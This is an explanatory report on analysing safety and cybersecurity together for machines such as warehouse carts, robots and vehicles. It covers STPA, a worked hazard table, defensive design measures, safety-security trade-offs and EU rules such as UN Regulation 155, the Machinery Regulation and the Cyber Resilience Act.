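*Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) uses the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, which the pilots set before landing. The brakes might not act because the controller wrongly concludes that the aircraft has already stopped, for instance because the measured wheel speed briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is active. To include security, analysts also ask how an adversary could produce the same false reading or block the correct one.

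Leveson argues that intent matters little, because an explosion does the same harm whether or not somebody meant it, and the best protection is often the same. In her example, Stuxnet, a mechanical limiter would have stopped the centrifuges from spinning too fast, whatever had caused the command. She is right about that hazard, but an earlier version of Stuxnet was built to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges, which a speed limiter would not have prevented. Intent can also change which protection works. Several identical sensors, for example, guard against random faults better than against an intruder.

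The more practical objection is that STPA gives a team little help in imagining attackers, because it does not describe their skills, their aims or how they might get in. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019) notes that the security analysis comes only after the safety analysis and considers whether a different arrangement would work better. Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017) developed another joint version, STPA-SafeSec, for systems such as power grids.

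Schmittner, Ma and colleagues start with the components instead, asking how each one could fail and how somebody could attack it. This would turn up a forgotten radio on the cart that no diagram of commands includes, but it also produces long lists of attacks that could never hurt anyone. The two approaches seem to complement each other, but a team that can use only one would probably do better to start with the unsafe commands, since there are fewer of them.

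### One unsafe action on a warehouse cart

At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse cart has to begin braking 1.30 metres from an obstacle to stop 0.25 metres short of it. The unsafe action is failing to brake when a person is within 1.30 metres.

| Why the cart does not brake | Cause by fault | Cause by intrusion | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner reading is wrong | Dust on the lens | False readings on the cart's network | Wire the scanner directly to the brake controller, and treat a blocked lens as a person ahead |
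| The stored braking rate is too high | A technician types 3 instead of 1.5 | Somebody changes the value remotely | Reject values above 1.6, and require a key on the cart for any change |
| The order to brake never arrives | The main computer freezes | A flood of false messages | Apply the brakes unless an "all clear" message arrives every 0.1 seconds |
| The motor obeys another order | A forgotten test program is still running | A forged drive command | Check the sender, and cut motor power while the scanner detects somebody |
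| The brakes do not grip | Worn pads | A command selects the maintenance mode that releases them | Test the brakes every shift, and allow release only by a hand lever |

The second row supports Leveson's position. An intruder who set the braking rate to the highest accepted value, 1.6, would reduce the final gap from 25 centimetres to about 20. The limit on accepted values makes both the typing error and the attack nearly harmless, so the team does not have to decide which is more likely.

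In the third row, the cause does matter. A simple timer is enough to detect a frozen computer, but an intruder on the network could keep sending "all clear", so the message also needs proof of its origin or its own wire. With the timer, the cart may travel another 15 centimetres before it detects that the messages have stopped, so the designers have to increase the braking distance to 1.45 metres.

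With only a hazard analysis, engineers would probably have found everything in the fault column and added the timer, but not the proof of origin. With only a threat analysis, they might have ranked theft of the warehouse's stock data above all five rows.

### What each design measure blocks

The requirements in the table draw on a small set of general measures.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
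|---|---|---|
| Separated networks | An intruder in the office or media system reaching the motors | Traffic that the designers allow across the boundary |
| Authenticated commands | Forged orders from a component without the key | False orders from a component that holds the key |
| Signed updates | Altered software | Flaws in genuine software, and a stolen signing key |
| Protected parameters | Remote changes to limits | Somebody with physical access |
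| Hard-wired emergency stop | Software that ignores the order to stop | Harm that happens before anybody presses it |
| Physical limits on speed and force | Any command beyond the limit | Harm within the limit |

The sender authenticates a command by computing a short tag from it, a counter and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the command if the tags differ. The counter lets the receiver reject a genuine command that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

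A message on an ordinary car network holds only 8 bytes of data, so a 3-byte tag and a 1-byte counter leave 4 bytes for the command. A 3-byte tag has about 16.8 million possible values, so an intruder who guessed 100 times a second would succeed after about two days on average. The receiver should notice the wrong guesses long before then, but if it responds by ignoring all further messages, the intruder can block genuine commands.

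Signed updates also need a check on the version number. An old release carries a genuine signature, so an intruder could install it to bring back a flaw the maker has fixed. However, a strict ban on older versions would stop staff from undoing a faulty update. One solution is to let staff restore the previous version only at the machine, with a key.

A hard-wired emergency stop cuts power to the motors without going through the control software. On a mobile cart, the button has to be on the cart, and a person has to reach it while the cart is moving. A button on the warehouse wall needs a radio link, which an intruder can jam.

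Physical limits are the only measure in the table that works without detecting anything or relying on anyone to act. The designers can gear the cart's motor so that it cannot exceed 1.6 metres per second at full power, or fit a clutch that slips when the arm pushes too hard. These limits are permanent, so a customer who later wants a faster cart has to buy new hardware.

### Where safety and security conflict

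#### Patching against recertification

Security flaws need quick repairs, but every repair must first be tested for safety. If a manufacturer issues a security update every month and the safety tests take six weeks, a newer update is always out before machines receive the last one. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, describes the same dilemma for updates to autonomous vehicles. Plant operators often respond by not updating, as some did with the vulnerable Triconex controllers.

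The best way to limit safety retesting after a security update is to keep the safety function small and separate, so that it needs retesting only when its own code changes. The maker has to prove that the separation holds, because an update to other software could overload a shared processor and delay the brakes. While an update is being tested, the operator can reduce the risk by closing the network connection that an attacker would need to exploit the flaw. Releasing the update in stages limits the damage if it is faulty.

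#### Locking out intruders against letting anyone press stop

For security, a machine should obey only authorised people, but the person who sees someone trapped may be a visitor without a password. Designers can therefore let anybody stop the machine but only an authorised person restart it. Releasing the emergency button should not set the machine moving again.

If anyone can press the stop button on a machine, somebody will occasionally do it for fun, which is acceptable in a warehouse. Remote stops need more protection, because an open one lets a stranger halt a whole fleet. The Vision 60 robot, for example, accepted stop commands from anyone on its Wi-Fi. A machine should therefore verify that a remote stop button belongs to it, without checking who is pressing it. Passwords can also lock out operators, as happened when the intruder at the Polish heating plant changed them.

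The rule that anyone may stop the machine does not suit a humanoid robot or a car in fast traffic, because both need a controlled stop.

#### Failing safe against denial of service

The timer on the cart's brakes protects people, but it also lets an intruder with a jammer stop every cart in the building. Removing the timer would be a mistake, because the same jammer could then prevent the carts from braking.

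A better design makes the cart's response depend on which signal it has lost. If it loses the office network, it can keep driving with its own scanner. If it loses messages from its main computer, it can slow to 0.3 metres per second, a speed at which it can stop within 9 centimetres, and creep out of the aisle. It has to stop completely only when it loses the scanner or the brakes. An intruder can still slow the warehouse down, but has less reason to try. This approach is harder to use in cars and ships, because stopping can itself be hazardous.

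### What the rules require

By December 2026 some of these measures were law in the European Union, while others remained voluntary.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | In force in the EU for new types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Security engineering for road vehicles | Voluntary, but carmakers use it to support approval under Regulation 155 |
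| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their work cells | Voluntary |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |

#### Vehicles

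Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a certificate for its process for managing security, from development until the cars are on the road. The carmaker must also show that it has identified and dealt with the risks for each type of vehicle, and then keep watching for attacks. A companion regulation, 156, covers software updates and requires the maker to check whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. The EU is extending Regulation 155 to motorcycles and other light vehicles, from 11 December 2027 for new types and 11 June 2029 for existing ones, according to the European Commission. The United States does not apply Regulation 155, and its road safety agency relies on guidance.

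The regulation affected the market. Porsche, for example, stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because it had not redesigned the car's electronics to comply.

#### Plant and robots

IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones with controlled connections between them. The operator picks a target security level for each zone, from 1, which covers accidental misuse, to 4, which covers a skilled and well-funded attacker. Under the standard's system requirements, security measures should not interfere with essential functions such as a safety shutdown, which also addresses the conflict over stop buttons.

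The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity only as far as it affects the safety of the robot. The standard applies to industrial arms, while warehouse carts come under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation makes protection against tampering a condition of sale. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must record interventions in that software. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could lead to a hazard.

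A cart sold before 20 January 2027 falls under the older 2006 directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025), while one sold on or after that date has to meet the new requirements. Some older guides give the date as 14 January, which a correction to the regulation later changed (IBF Solutions).

Manufacturers have little time to meet these requirements. The harmonised standard for them, EN 50742, covers accidental and malicious corruption that leads to hazards, according to VDE's *Safety of machinery* (2026). The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) give October 2026 as the target for publication. The consultancy IBF Solutions describes a final draft, but it is unclear whether the finished standard has been published. Without a harmonised standard, makers of some high-risk machines cannot certify compliance with the new requirements themselves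 and need an independent body. Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid, but their holders may need a supplementary cybersecurity assessment.

In January 2026 a group of industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) argues that manufacturers would otherwise have to complete two rounds of compliance within 11 months. The associations estimate the cost at over €1 million for each platform architecture, including €1.2 million for six full-time staff over two years. The European trade union confederation, ETUC, strongly opposed the delay.

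The associations' concern about the missing standard is reasonable, but machines stay in use for many years, so equipment installed during an 11-month delay might run without these protections into the 2040s. In April the Commission foresaw no delay, and none seems to have been granted since. A later EU regulation amended the machinery rules, but Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date in its note on the amendment.

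#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software, including robots. It excludes cars, which are covered by Regulation 155, and marine equipment, which has its own rules. From December 2027 manufacturers will have to design products securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years, though a plant controller may run for decades.

The reporting duties are already in force and also cover products sold before they began. A manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a flaw in its product must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026)). An intrusion into the channel that delivers a manufacturer's security updates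 also counts as a severe incident, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026).

The reporting duty does not apply to a flaw that researchers have found but nobody has maliciously exploited. Unitree would therefore not have had to report the Bluetooth flaws in its robots unless it had reliable evidence that intruders were using them.

### Evidence that any of this reduces harm

There seems to be no study showing that joint analysis or any of these rules has reduced injuries. The evidence for individual measures comes mostly from tests and incidents, such as the corrupted firmware at the Polish wind farms. Leveson writes that system-theoretic methods outperformed traditional ones in all of "a hundred or so" comparisons, but her chapter gives no data for them. The comparisons also appear to concern how well a method finds dangerous scenarios, and finding a scenario doesn't guarantee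 that a team will prevent it.

Better data would be hard to get because harmful intrusions are so rare. If a country averaged four injuries a year from hijacked machines and a new rule halved that rate, about one year in seven would still have four or more by chance. If the rule did nothing, about one year in four would have two or fewer. Regulators would need many years of counts to tell whether the rule had worked.

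They would also need to recognise which accidents involved tampering. The Commission has ordered a study of accidents with high-risk machinery, but its contractor has had to work with inconsistent national data and limited detail. Several participants in the April meeting wanted the study to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident. Investigators who cannot yet tell whether a machine was at fault are unlikely to find out whether somebody had tampered with it.
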